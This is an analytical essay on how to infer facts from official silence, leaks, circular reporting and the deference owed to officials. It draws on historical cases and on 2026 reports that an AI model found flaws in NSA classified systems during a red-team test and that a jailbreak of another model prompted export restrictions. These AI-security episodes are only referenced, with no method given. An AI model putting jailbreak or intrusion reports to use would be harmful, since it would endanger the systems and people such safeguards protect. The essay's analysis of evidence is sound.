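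Suppose that every number is equally likely and that buyers at first assume an unlabelled box holds 50 apples, the average. Sellers with more than 50 would lose money by saying nothing, so they label their boxes. Buyers realise this and lower their estimate for unlabelled boxes to 25. Sellers with between 26 and 50 apples now gain by labelling theirs, which lowers the estimate to about 12. This continues until only a seller with no apples has nothing to gain from a label, and buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty.

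The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything. The proof requires that communication costs nothing and that buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

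If the argument's conditions all hold, a company that says a jailbreak was harmless but withholds the test results should worry us, because it would have published reassuring results. But at least one of those conditions may not hold, so the company could have reassuring results and still withhold them.

#### Costs and legal bans

If disclosure has a downside, some good news stays hidden. Suppose labelling a box costs the seller the value of ten apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then do better by not labelling, and an unlabelled box holds ten apples on average. Buyers should still expect fewer apples in it than in a typical box, but they should no longer assume it is empty. If labelling costs more than the value of 50 apples, nobody labels, and buyers should keep their original estimate of 50.

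The prison terms for disclosing secrets are severe enough to keep most officials silent, whether a file is alarming or dull. Publishing a working jailbreak is also risky, because attackers could use it.

A legal ban does not bind everyone equally, though. An official with the power to declassify can release good news and hold back bad news. If such officials have often released good news, their silence is some evidence of bad news in a way that a junior analyst's is not.

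#### Officials who may know nothing

The apple seller has counted the apples, but an agency may have nothing to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. In one, investors are unsure whether the managers have any information, so they cannot distinguish managers who are withholding bad news from those who know nothing.

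Suppose there is a 75% chance that the seller has counted the apples, and that sellers who haven't counted must leave the box unlabelled. Of 100 sellers, 25 have not counted, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. Another 25 have counted and found fewer than about 33, with an average of about 17. If both groups stay silent, unlabelled boxes hold about 33 apples on average, so only sellers who counted more than that will label their boxes. Silence therefore lowers the buyers' estimate from 50 to 33, although half the silent sellers have no count to hide.

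If p is the chance that the seller knows the number, the cutoff in this example is

cutoff = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

At p = 99% the cutoff is about 9, so silence is much more damning. The timing of a refusal therefore matters. On the day of an outage, an agency may not know the cause. Six months later it probably does, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its silence, although secrecy law may still be a good one.

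#### What the silent party wants people to believe

Buyers know that the seller wants the box to seem full, but it can be harder to tell which facts a government wants to reveal. After a failure in its own network, an agency wants to show that the cause was harmless, so silence may suggest that the cause was embarrassing. Officials who have restricted a company's product want to show that the danger was real, so if they are free to publish their evidence and don't, the evidence may be weak. An observer who assumes that silence always hides something frightening would mistake this second kind of silence for evidence of danger.

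Silence can even be weak evidence that nothing went wrong where the law punishes people for concealing incidents, but only if disclosures reach the public. California's confidential incident reports do not, so the absence of a public report there offers little reassurance.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of the disclosure argument. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a second player, the receiver, or stayed silent. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one.

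If everyone reasons as Grossman's buyers do, a silent sender must have a 1, and the receiver should guess 1. A receiver who ignores the sender's motives would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. In the experiment, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders predicted receivers' responses accurately on average, and adjusted how much they withheld accordingly.

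People following classified incidents rarely get such feedback, because the truth may take decades to come out. The finding is therefore relevant, but it does not show that the public trusts governments too much. Every sender in the experiment knew the number and was free to show it, whereas officials may not know the answer, or the law may forbid them to give it. A reader who was as suspicious of their silence as a well-trained receiver would often be too suspicious.

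Underreaction to silence may also encourage more of it. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* models a stock market in which prices do not fully reflect the bad news that silence implies, so firms face less pressure to disclose and disclose less.

### Flerov and the missing fission papers

Outsiders can notice when a group that publishes regularly goes silent, but they have no such baseline for an agency that is always secretive. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover the spontaneous fission of uranium in 1940, noticed such a change during the Second World War. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he was an air force lieutenant when he saw that foreign publications no longer carried articles on uranium, as they regularly had before the war. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were trying to build an atomic bomb.

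Flerov wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov and several officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin, according to *Georgy Flerov*. The Nuclear Museum says his letter to Kurchatov contained pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. Flerov had technical reasons to think a bomb possible, which made his claim fairly plausible before he considered the missing papers.

He was right about the secrecy. Western countries had banned such publications after the war began, according to the *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. But the war could have stopped the papers even without a bomb project. In the Soviet Union, many fission researchers had joined the army, the leading laboratories had moved east and the research had stopped. A foreign physicist who noticed the lack of Soviet fission papers in early 1942 and inferred a large bomb programme would have been wrong.

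Flerov's evidence was stronger than a general wartime lull in publishing because the gap was narrow. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he had obtained recent foreign journals and that the nuclear articles were missing from them. Journals were still appearing and reaching him, so lost mail or a complete halt to publishing could not explain the gap. If, for illustration, such a gap had a 90% chance of appearing with secret bomb work under way and a 20% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 4.5. That would raise a 20% prior probability of secret bomb work to 53%, so the inference could be sound and still fall well short of proof.

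The missing papers were stronger evidence of secrecy than of progress towards a bomb. Flerov reportedly pointed to silence in Germany as well as in Britain and the United States, and Germany never built a bomb. Governments might also have hidden fission research as a precaution, before knowing whether a weapon would work.

His letters were not the only reason the Soviet programme began. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, write that Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American effort shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. Spies could supply details that could not be inferred from a gap in a journal. The Wilson Center Digital Archive credits both scientists and intelligence reports with prodding Stalin into starting a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943.

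Flerov's success is also weak evidence of how often such inferences are correct. He is famous because he was right, and people who wrongly inferred a secret weapon from other gaps in the literature have mostly been forgotten.

#### Breaks in a habit

Suppose an AI developer publishes hacking test results for 19 out of every 20 models when it has nothing alarming to report, and never publishes them when it does. A missing result is then 20 times as likely if the result was alarming than if it wasn't, which is enough to raise a 5% prior probability of an alarming result to 51%. If another developer never publishes hacking results, a missing result is equally likely either way and leaves the prior at 5%, because outsiders had no reason to expect publication.

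Before relying on a ratio like 20, an observer should look for ordinary reasons why the developer might have stopped reporting. It may have missed a deadline, hired more cautious lawyers or started to worry about competitors. If other kinds of test results disappeared at the same time, a general change of policy is more likely. One decision could also explain five missing reports in a row, so an observer should not treat them as five independent pieces of evidence.

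A new secrecy rule also changes how much official silence is normal. If an agency that used to publish measurements of AI models' hacking abilities stops doing so under the classified process that the White House ordered in June 2026, we can infer that the rule took effect, but not that the latest model did anything alarming.

### Refusals to comment in 2026

The White House's failure to answer Herrera and Nolan's questions about the June order is weak evidence by itself, since press offices leave many questions unanswered for ordinary reasons. The Commerce Department was silent for longer. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls without having explained them, even to Anthropic. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that it had reviewed the national security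 concerns first. The department probably knew by then what the evidence amounted to, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its silence.

The administration did comment at times. Sacks and several unnamed officials defended the order, but they published no technical evidence for it. This modestly favours the view that they had little beyond Amazon's report. Suppose there was a 70% chance that they would publish no technical evidence if they had strong further evidence, because much of it would be classified, and a 90% chance if they didn't. The likelihood ratio for strong further evidence is about 0.78, which would lower a 50% prior probability that they had it to 44%. A reader who thinks that secrecy law would have kept such evidence hidden in nearly every case should barely change their estimate.

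Silence can also seem more meaningful when a dramatic report is circulating. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman of how investors judge a company when outside news about it may be unreliable. Investors interpret the news and the managers' silence in light of each other, although the link between the two is imperfect. The same could happen with Semafor's report that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. It would be a mistake to find the government's silence suspicious because of the report and then treat that silence as a reason to believe it.

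Amazon declined to describe its advice to governments, citing a policy of not sharing such details. If Amazon follows that policy whether it volunteered a warning or officials asked for one, the refusal does not help decide between the two accounts. One earlier case in which Amazon did describe its advice would make the policy a weaker explanation for the refusal.

Anthropic's statement left out the request to fix the jailbreak that Sacks described on X. Although Anthropic was freer to talk about its own conversations, this omission was probably not a refusal to answer him. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) shows that the company's objections were already in the press in the early hours of Saturday 13 June, Washington time, so the statement probably came before Sacks's post. Silence after the post would be better evidence, unless Anthropic was holding back to protect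 its negotiations with the government.

A refusal to discuss the results of the Mythos test would have a likelihood ratio close to one, because the NSA would have good reason not to describe flaws in classified networks whether the model had found three or three hundred.

The NSA behaved differently in November, when it acknowledged its network problem on the day CNN reported it and offered a harmless explanation. This makes its future silences a little easier to interpret. If a similar failure becomes public and the agency says nothing for weeks, outsiders can ask why it didn't offer a harmless explanation this time. But one precedent is weak evidence, and the agency may have spoken only because the leak had made the outage hard to ignore.

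## What leaks and anonymous sources show

When officials refuse to comment, reporters turn to people who will talk anonymously. Much of what the public knows about the three 2026 cases came from them. An unnamed official may be an analyst risking prison or a press officer following instructions, and readers usually can't tell which.

### Leaks, plants and "pleaks"

An unauthorised leak comes from someone whose superiors did not approve the disclosure. A planted disclosure has their approval, but the source stays anonymous so that the disclosure looks unauthorised. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, David Pozen (2013), a law professor who interviewed journalists and officials about the practice, thinks that much of what Americans call leaking falls somewhere between the two, and he calls these cases "pleaks". For instance, a cabinet member who often briefs reporters might pass on a secret without asking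 anyone, trusting that the president won't mind.

Pozen wanted to explain why the US government has harsh laws against leaking but rarely enforces them. In the 96 years from the Espionage Act to 2013, it brought roughly a dozen cases over leaks to the media, most of them under the Obama administration. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and that a trial could expose more secrets. Pozen argues that senior officials also benefit from the leaks. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, readers would recognise any unpunished disclosure as a plant and trust it less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks*, a summary of his article, adds that leaks can serve as a safety valve and a covert messaging system.

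Sagar (2013), a political scientist, replied that legal, technological and political constraints have left the executive branch unable and unwilling to stop leaks. On both views, most leaks go unpunished, so the lack of a leak investigation is hardly evidence that officials planted a story. An aggressive investigation is better evidence that they didn't plant it.

Leakers are often senior. According to the Hudson Institute's *Secrecy Leaks and Selective Prosecution*, White House aides and cabinet officials have leaked heavily in all recent administrations, even as presidents complained about it. McCraw and Gikow (2011) write that the executive branch often needed leaks to advance its agenda or fight internal battles. An anonymous official may therefore be speaking to the public to gain an advantage in a dispute with another department.

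### How motive changes the likelihood ratio

A source with a motive to make a claim may still be telling the truth, but the motive makes the source more likely to make the claim even when it is false, which moves the likelihood ratio closer to one. The table gives invented figures for three people who might tell a reporter that a jailbreak was dangerous, assuming a 20% prior probability that it was.

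| Speaker | Would say so if it was dangerous | Would say so if it was not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official defending a restriction | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 25% |
| Analyst with no stake in the dispute | 15% | 5% | 3 | 43% |
| Employee of the model's developer | 10% | 1% | 10 | 71% |

The employee seldom talks, but would almost never say this if the jailbreak were harmless, because saying so hurts the company that pays them. The official's statement is much weaker evidence, even though the official may have seen better information. If the employee had a grudge against the company, they might say the same thing 5% of the time when it was false, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 2.

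A person who leaks without permission risks their job or prison, which is a reason to think they are sincere. But they can still be wrong, especially if need-to-know rules let them see only part of the file. An official who plants a story may have seen the whole file and disclose only the parts that help their case. Officials who plant stories want reporters to believe them next time, so they have some reason to avoid claims that someone can quickly disprove. A planted story may therefore be accurate in every detail and still mislead through what it omits.

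CNN's report in November that the NSA's internal network was down was easy to check, because many employees would have known at once if it was false. Semafor's report in June that a group linked to China had used the Fable jailbreak was much harder to check, and it helped officials who were defending the order. The report should change our beliefs only a little if one of those officials supplied it, but more if the source was an official who opposed the order and so had no wish to make the order look justified.

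### Leaks as a selected sample

Reporters don't hear from a random sample of insiders. Suppose ten people have read the results of a secret test, and two of them are alarmed. Suppose also that an alarmed reader has a 50% chance of calling a reporter and an unalarmed one has a 5% chance. On average, the press then hears from one alarmed person and 0.4 unalarmed people, so about 71% of the sources are alarmed, although only 20% of the readers were. Editors add to the effect if they prefer the more surprising account.

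An insider's claim is also weaker evidence when more people could have made it. Suppose each insider has a 20% chance of telling a reporter that an incident was serious if it was, and a 2% chance if it wasn't, perhaps through misunderstanding or spite. If five people know about the incident, the chance that at least one makes the claim is 67% if it is true and about 10% if it is false, so the claim is about 7 times as likely to surface if it is true. If 100 people know, a true claim is almost certain to surface, but a false one has an 87% chance of surfacing, so the ratio falls to about 1.15.

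A single alarming quotation from a large agency is weak evidence, because an agency that size will have someone who believes almost any given claim. It would help to know how many insiders the reporter asked and how many disagreed, but newspapers seldom print these numbers.

### When several reports share one source

Several reports can seem to confirm one another while resting on the same source, which is called circular reporting. Suppose a claim has a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and three newspapers each publish a report that is three times as likely if the claim is true. If the reports are independent, the odds become

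1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or 75%

If all three rest on one source, only the first report counts:

1/9 × 3 = 1/3, or 25%

Readers usually don't know whether three matching stories come from one source or three. Their estimate should be much closer to 25% than to the midpoint of 50%, because one talkative source can easily produce all three stories, while three separate sources will often stay silent even when the claim is true.

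Suppose three newspapers each rely on an anonymous source, and any source would make a particular claim 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If the newspapers have three independent sources, all three will report the claim 21.6% of the time if it is true and 0.8% of the time if it is false. If they share one source, those figures are 60% and 20%. If independent sources and a shared source were equally likely beforehand, the chance of seeing three reports is 40.8% if the claim is true and 10.4% if it is false. Three reports are therefore only about 3.9 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, compared with 27 times if the sources are known to be independent.

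| Chance beforehand that the reports share a source | Probability of the claim after three reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 25% |

Even a 10% suspicion of a shared source removes a large part of the apparent confirmation. Some signs should raise that suspicion:

- The reports use the same unusual phrase, or make the same mistake.
- They credit or link to the same earlier article.
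- The later reports add no detail that the first one lacked.
- Their sources could have learned the fact only from the same meeting, document or person.
- They appear within a day or two of each other, with no new event to prompt them.

Copies of a wire story are the simplest case of several reports sharing one source. The Associated Press article about the Mythos test appeared on both Netscape's news page and the Winnipeg Free Press website. A search engine returns these as two results, but both contain the same reporter's interview with one official. It is harder to notice when two reporters have separately interviewed two people who attended the same briefing.

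A second report is stronger evidence if it includes something the first source could not have known, such as a log entry or an observation from another site.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence agencies have long tried to judge the quality of a source separately from the quality of its information. NATO members use the "Admiralty" system, which gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

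| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A good source can pass on a false rumour, which might be graded B5, and a known liar can say something that photographs confirm, which would be graded E1. An F means only that the grader has no record to judge the source by, not that the source is bad. Most anonymous officials are an F to newspaper readers, but the reporter knows who they are and may have good reason to give them a B.

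A grade of 1, the highest, requires confirmation from independent sources. A grader who doesn't notice that two reports share an origin can give this grade to circular reporting.

Graders find it hard to use the two scales independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), in a study of US Army reporting, found that graders mostly gave matching pairs such as B2. If the number usually matches the letter, it adds little information. Samet (1975) asked army officers to turn the grades into probabilities, and their answers for the same grade varied widely.

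Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy*, ran two experiments with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. The analysts saw only a report's grades and classification level, and estimated how likely the information was to be accurate. When the two grades conflicted, as in A5, the analysts agreed less with each other and were less consistent when they judged the same combination again. Such conflicts are the reason the system has two scales. Classification level had no significant effect on the estimates, which is reassuring because it indicates how damaging a disclosure would be, not whether the information is true.

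The grades are still useful as a checklist because they remind readers to assess the source and the claim separately. But they don't replace a likelihood ratio, since "usually reliable" could describe someone who is right 60% or 95% of the time, and a source's record on one subject may not carry over to another.

### How Senator Warner's claim changed

Warner's claim that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems began as a brief remark at a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June, according to the Associated Press. He attributed it to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. *The Economist* then printed the quotation, and most later versions seem to come from its article.

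Lenta.ru's *Нейросеть взломала засекреченные данные Агентства национальной безопасности США* (2026), a Russian news report that cites *The Economist*, changed "our classified systems" to the NSA's classified systems. The next day TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* (2026), which also cites *The Economist*, made the same change, and its headline added that the test "would explain the ban". The article acknowledged that no government agency had confirmed the claim. It also called the claim the most cited explanation for the June order, but a claim can become the most cited without any new evidence.

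Some later versions left Warner out. On 25 June the Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, ran a Reuters summary of the Associated Press story under a sub-headline that attributed the quotation with the words "NSA chief says". Readers of that line would think they were reading the general's own words rather than a senator's recollection of them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. According to the AI-generated summary in its entry *Anthropic AI Models Implicated in NSA System Breach, Prompting Export Ban*, both Mythos and Fable 5 breached NSA systems, "leading to" the export ban. No earlier account had included Fable in the test. A second AI-generated note in the same entry explains that the monitor classed the event as a hazard, not an incident, because nobody had reported actual exploitation or harm. The entry therefore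 contradicts itself, and a researcher who copied only its title or summary into a dataset would record a breach.

#### The corrections

Shashank Joshi, who wrote the line in *The Economist*, later said he had quoted Warner accurately but should have added caveats. A US official had since told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd. The official said Rudd did speak of hours, not weeks, but was describing a red-team exercise on internal networks. The newsletter post *The Once and Future Fable 4* reproduces Joshi's correction along with a report by Dustin Volz and Julian Barnes of the New York Times. Officials told them that the NSA's testers had started inside classified systems cut off from the internet, in conditions an adversary would be extremely unlikely to reproduce.

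Constantin (2026) stressed in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the narrower account given to the Associated Press came from one unnamed official, and that nobody had claimed the systems were compromised from outside.

These corrections deserve some suspicion too. The officials had an obvious interest in reassuring the public about classified networks, and would probably have played down the break-ins whether or not they happened. Their accounts may also have come from one person, or from colleagues working from the same talking points. The officials' admissions are better evidence, because someone who only wanted to reassure the public would have left them out. They told the Times that NSA analysts, who already had high expectations, were stunned by what Mythos could do in the tests.

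| Link in the story | Who supports it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| NSA testers used Mythos on classified systems | Warner and several unnamed officials | Well; nobody disputes it |
| It found flaws within hours | Warner and the official who spoke to the Associated Press | Fairly well, though they may share a source |
| It broke into almost all the systems | Warner, second-hand | Weakly; an unnamed official says he misunderstood |
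| Fable 5 took part | The OECD summary alone | Not at all |
| The test led to the June order | TechSpot's headline and the OECD summary, by inference | Possible, but only the timing supports it |

The timing has some value as evidence. Warner spoke about the test the day before the order, so the test came first, and some officials already knew its results when the government restricted the models.

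But if the test alone had been enough to prompt the order, officials could have acted before Fable came out. They acted within a day or so of hearing about Amazon's jailbreak, and Sacks also gave the jailbreak as the reason. The test may well have made the jailbreak look more frightening to anyone who knew about both, but that is a weaker claim than the test "leading to" the order. Joshi's official added that the NSA's red teams had since lost access to Mythos. If the NSA's findings had prompted the order, its drafters would probably have taken more care to preserve the agency's access, although officials in a hurry can overlook such things.

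### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. It took about 15 years to establish publicly how they had caught it, and for most of that time outsiders had little evidence except testimony.

Émigré publications and then Western newspapers reported an accident at a military biological facility in the city. Some reports put the deaths in the hundreds or above a thousand, and most relied on secondhand sources. When the US government raised the matter in March 1980, Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on meat from infected animals. American officials had a Cold War motive to allege a biological weapons accident, and Soviet officials had a strong motive to deny one because it would have been evidence that their country was violating the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

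The meat story had some evidence behind it. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region, animals near the city had died of it that spring, and local authorities had warned residents about uninspected meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States and presented the account in detail, with autopsy photographs. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and biological weapons expert, was among the American scientists who found it plausible.

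The length of the outbreak was weaker evidence for bad meat than it appeared. New cases kept appearing for about six weeks, which is easy to explain if people were still buying or storing bad meat, and harder to explain if everyone had inhaled spores on one day. But experiments on monkeys had shown that inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before causing disease.

The doctors' agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the state controlled what they could see and say. The KGB had confiscated hospital records of the outbreak. Several experts who rely on the same official file should count as roughly one source, however well qualified they are.

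#### Tissue, wind and a map

Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. In *Pathology of Inhalational Anthrax in 42 Cases from the Sverdlovsk Outbreak of 1979* (1993), they and their colleagues reported bleeding and dead tissue in the chest lymph nodes of all 42 victims they examined, a pattern that points to inhaled spores. Most of the victims also had bleeding in the gut, which the infection can cause after it spreads through the blood. So pictures of damaged intestines are nearly as likely if the victims inhaled the spores as if they ate contaminated meat.

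Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said in 1992 that the military was to blame. He had led the regional Communist Party during the outbreak, so he was well placed to know. But he gave no technical account, and he had political reasons to distance himself from the Soviet military.

Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. They used an official list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with families to work out where the victims had been in early April 1979. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) found in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in villages further south along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away.

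Weather records from the city's airport showed a wind blowing along that line on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Several victims lived elsewhere but had attended a course for army reservists inside the zone, and the course began that day.

People died in a narrow strip that began at a military laboratory and followed one day's wind, with dead sheep further along it. A release from the laboratory would produce much the same pattern, and there is no good reason contaminated meat would. The likelihood ratio is so large that even someone who had found the Soviet doctors convincing should have changed their mind, as Meselson did.

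The team still needed testimony to build the map, but they asked families where a relative had worked, not whether the army had caused the death. A widow would give the same address whether or not she believed the meat story. The wind measurements came from an airport whose staff had no reason to falsify them, and nobody could have arranged in 1979 for the weather data, the graves and the dead animals to match. These records were also independent of each other, unlike several versions of the same rumour.

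The émigré accounts were right about the source and often badly wrong about the number of deaths. Warner's claim may likewise describe a real test but exaggerate its result. The logs of the commands that Mythos ran and the dates on which the NSA patched its systems would be the equivalent of the wind records. Someone with access to the logs could check whether the model got into a system, and wouldn't have to decide whether Warner or the unnamed officials were more trustworthy.

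The 1994 study could not establish what the laboratory had been doing or what went wrong there. Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme who moved to the United States, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and failed to replace it before the next shift started the machines. He was not there and had heard the story from colleagues.

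## Whether to trust officials who have seen the evidence

Outsiders waited about 15 years for their own evidence about Sverdlovsk. When people can't wait that long, they often turn to officials who have read the secret file and will say what they concluded from it. To defer to these officials is to adopt their conclusion because they know more. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- Access: the officials have evidence that the public lacks.
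- Relevance: that evidence bears on the question the public is asking.
- Competence: the officials judge it well.
- Candour: they report their judgement honestly.

If all four are true, an outsider who disagrees with the officials is guessing about evidence the officials have seen. Officials are sometimes wrong, but the outsider has only leaks and silences to go on and will usually be wrong more often.

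Deference worked well in early 2022, when US officials warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine but mostly withheld their evidence. At a State Department briefing on 3 February, the Associated Press reporter Matt Lee asked for evidence that Russia was preparing to stage an attack as a pretext for invading, and the spokesman gave none. Many commentators doubted that a full invasion was coming, and Ukraine's government played down the danger. Russia invaded three weeks after the briefing. It was reasonable to ask for evidence, but people who believed the officials without it were better prepared.

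The argument needs all four premises to be true, so small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the argument. Suppose an official who satisfies all four is always right, while one who fails any of them calls an incident serious 80% of the time, whether or not it was. The table shows how much someone who sees a 20% chance that an incident was serious should raise that estimate when the official says it was.

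| Chance that each premise holds | Chance that all four hold | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 31 | 89% |
| 95% | 81% | 6.5 | 62% |
| 90% | 66% | 3.4 | 46% |
| 80% | 41% | 1.9 | 32% |

The figures in the table are calculated as if the premises were independent. If the premises tend to fail together, the chance that all four hold is higher.

### Access and relevance

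Officials differ greatly in what they have seen, and senior people often read summaries written by others. David Sacks's post about the June order contained no technical detail, so readers could not tell whether he had read Amazon's report or heard about it from colleagues. An official who has read a test's logs can offer their own judgement, while one who has only attended a briefing is mostly passing on the briefer's.

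Secret evidence can also be genuine but bear on a different question from the one an official's claim depends on. An unnamed official defended the order by saying that no other model posed the same threat. The NSA's records of the Mythos test would show what Mythos did on those networks, but not whether other companies' models could do the same, unless the NSA had tested those too.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, disputed this in a letter asking the government to lift the order. According to the Associated Press, they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The signers had an interest in keeping a useful tool, and officials may have known things about Mythos that they did not. But many signers regularly used other models for security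 work, so they could compare Mythos with those models from experience. Nobody could make that comparison from a secret file about Mythos alone.

### The secrecy heuristic

People may not ask what an official has seen if secrecy itself impresses them. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested whether Americans rate the same information more highly when they believe it is secret.

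In the first experiment, 97 people recruited online played State Department advisers deciding whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each politician. The researchers told some participants that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told the others the reverse. *How secrecy can distort data* (2013), an article about the research, reports that average support on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were secret and 3.01 when the favourable ones were.

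In the second experiment, 56 students read two real government papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, that argued different sides about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru in the 1990s. Students who thought the council's paper had been secret rated its quality at 8 out of 11 on average, while those who thought it had always been public gave it 6.89. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) gives a smaller overall difference, with averages of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public.

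The third experiment used a 1978 council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. People who believed the memo had been secret found it more accurate and useful, and thought the council's decisions had been wiser. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes an essay in which the researchers describe this result.

Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the labels must have caused the differences. The effects were modest, though, and the researchers chose obscure topics so that few participants would already have an opinion. Classification level did not significantly sway the professional analysts whom Mandel, Irwin and colleagues tested, so training or familiarity with secret documents may weaken the labels' influence.

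Several of Schneier's readers objected that the participants were being sensible. Officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read their words, and someone writing a secret paper can draw on every public source as well as the secret ones. Both points are fair and give some reason to trust a secret document. But in the AI cases of 2026, the public mostly had press statements about secret documents. The readers' points give much less reason to trust those, since officials write them for the public.

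The public may still find such statements persuasive. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two national survey experiments to argue that comments by unnamed officials can raise support for military action, because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

### Forecasts with and without classified access

Forecasting contests give a rough idea of how much classified access helps. US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market where analysts with access to classified information bet on world events, and the price served as the group's probability. Goldstein and colleagues compared the market's forecasts on 139 questions with those of the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers had no such access. The project's best method scored about 30% better.

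*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found that this result favors "superforecasters", the project's most accurate 2%, over analysts with secrets much less strongly than people often claim. The winning method pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Goldstein's team also picked it as the winner after seeing the results, and several other methods came within 2% of it.

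The volunteers did about as well as the analysts when both groups used prediction markets. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Much of the 30% therefore probably came from how the project combined its forecasts.

The tie between the two markets is still surprising if classified information is very useful for such questions. But few analysts traded in the agencies' market, and some may have been betting on countries they didn't work on. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) also points out that these analysts were self-selected. They may have been better forecasters than their colleagues, in which case the market would overstate how well the agencies forecast.

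Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and asked other analysts for their own probabilities before and after reading the reports. On average, reading the reports did not make the analysts more accurate. When they moved their probabilities in the opposite direction to the one a report implied, they tended to be right. The study had to rely on readers' guesses at the intended probabilities, because the reports used phrases such as "it is likely".

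Canadian analysts have a much better record. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Of these, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecasts averaged 0.074, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

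The analysts were also underconfident: the events they called likely happened even more often than they predicted. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. But those experts answered different questions, and some of the Canadian analysts' questions may have been easy. For example, one forecast was that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. The study shows that the analysts were accurate, but because no outsiders forecast the same events, it doesn't show how much classified information helped them.

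Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias, overconfidence, in 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were especially prone to believe false statements.

The difference probably has a lot to do with how the two groups made their judgements. Friedman's officials answered a survey quickly, while the Canadian analysts had to defend their reports, which their managers reviewed. The officials behind the June order acted within about a day of hearing about Amazon's jailbreak, so the survey may be the better guide to their judgement. A conclusion that took analysts months deserves more trust than one that people with the same clearances reached overnight.

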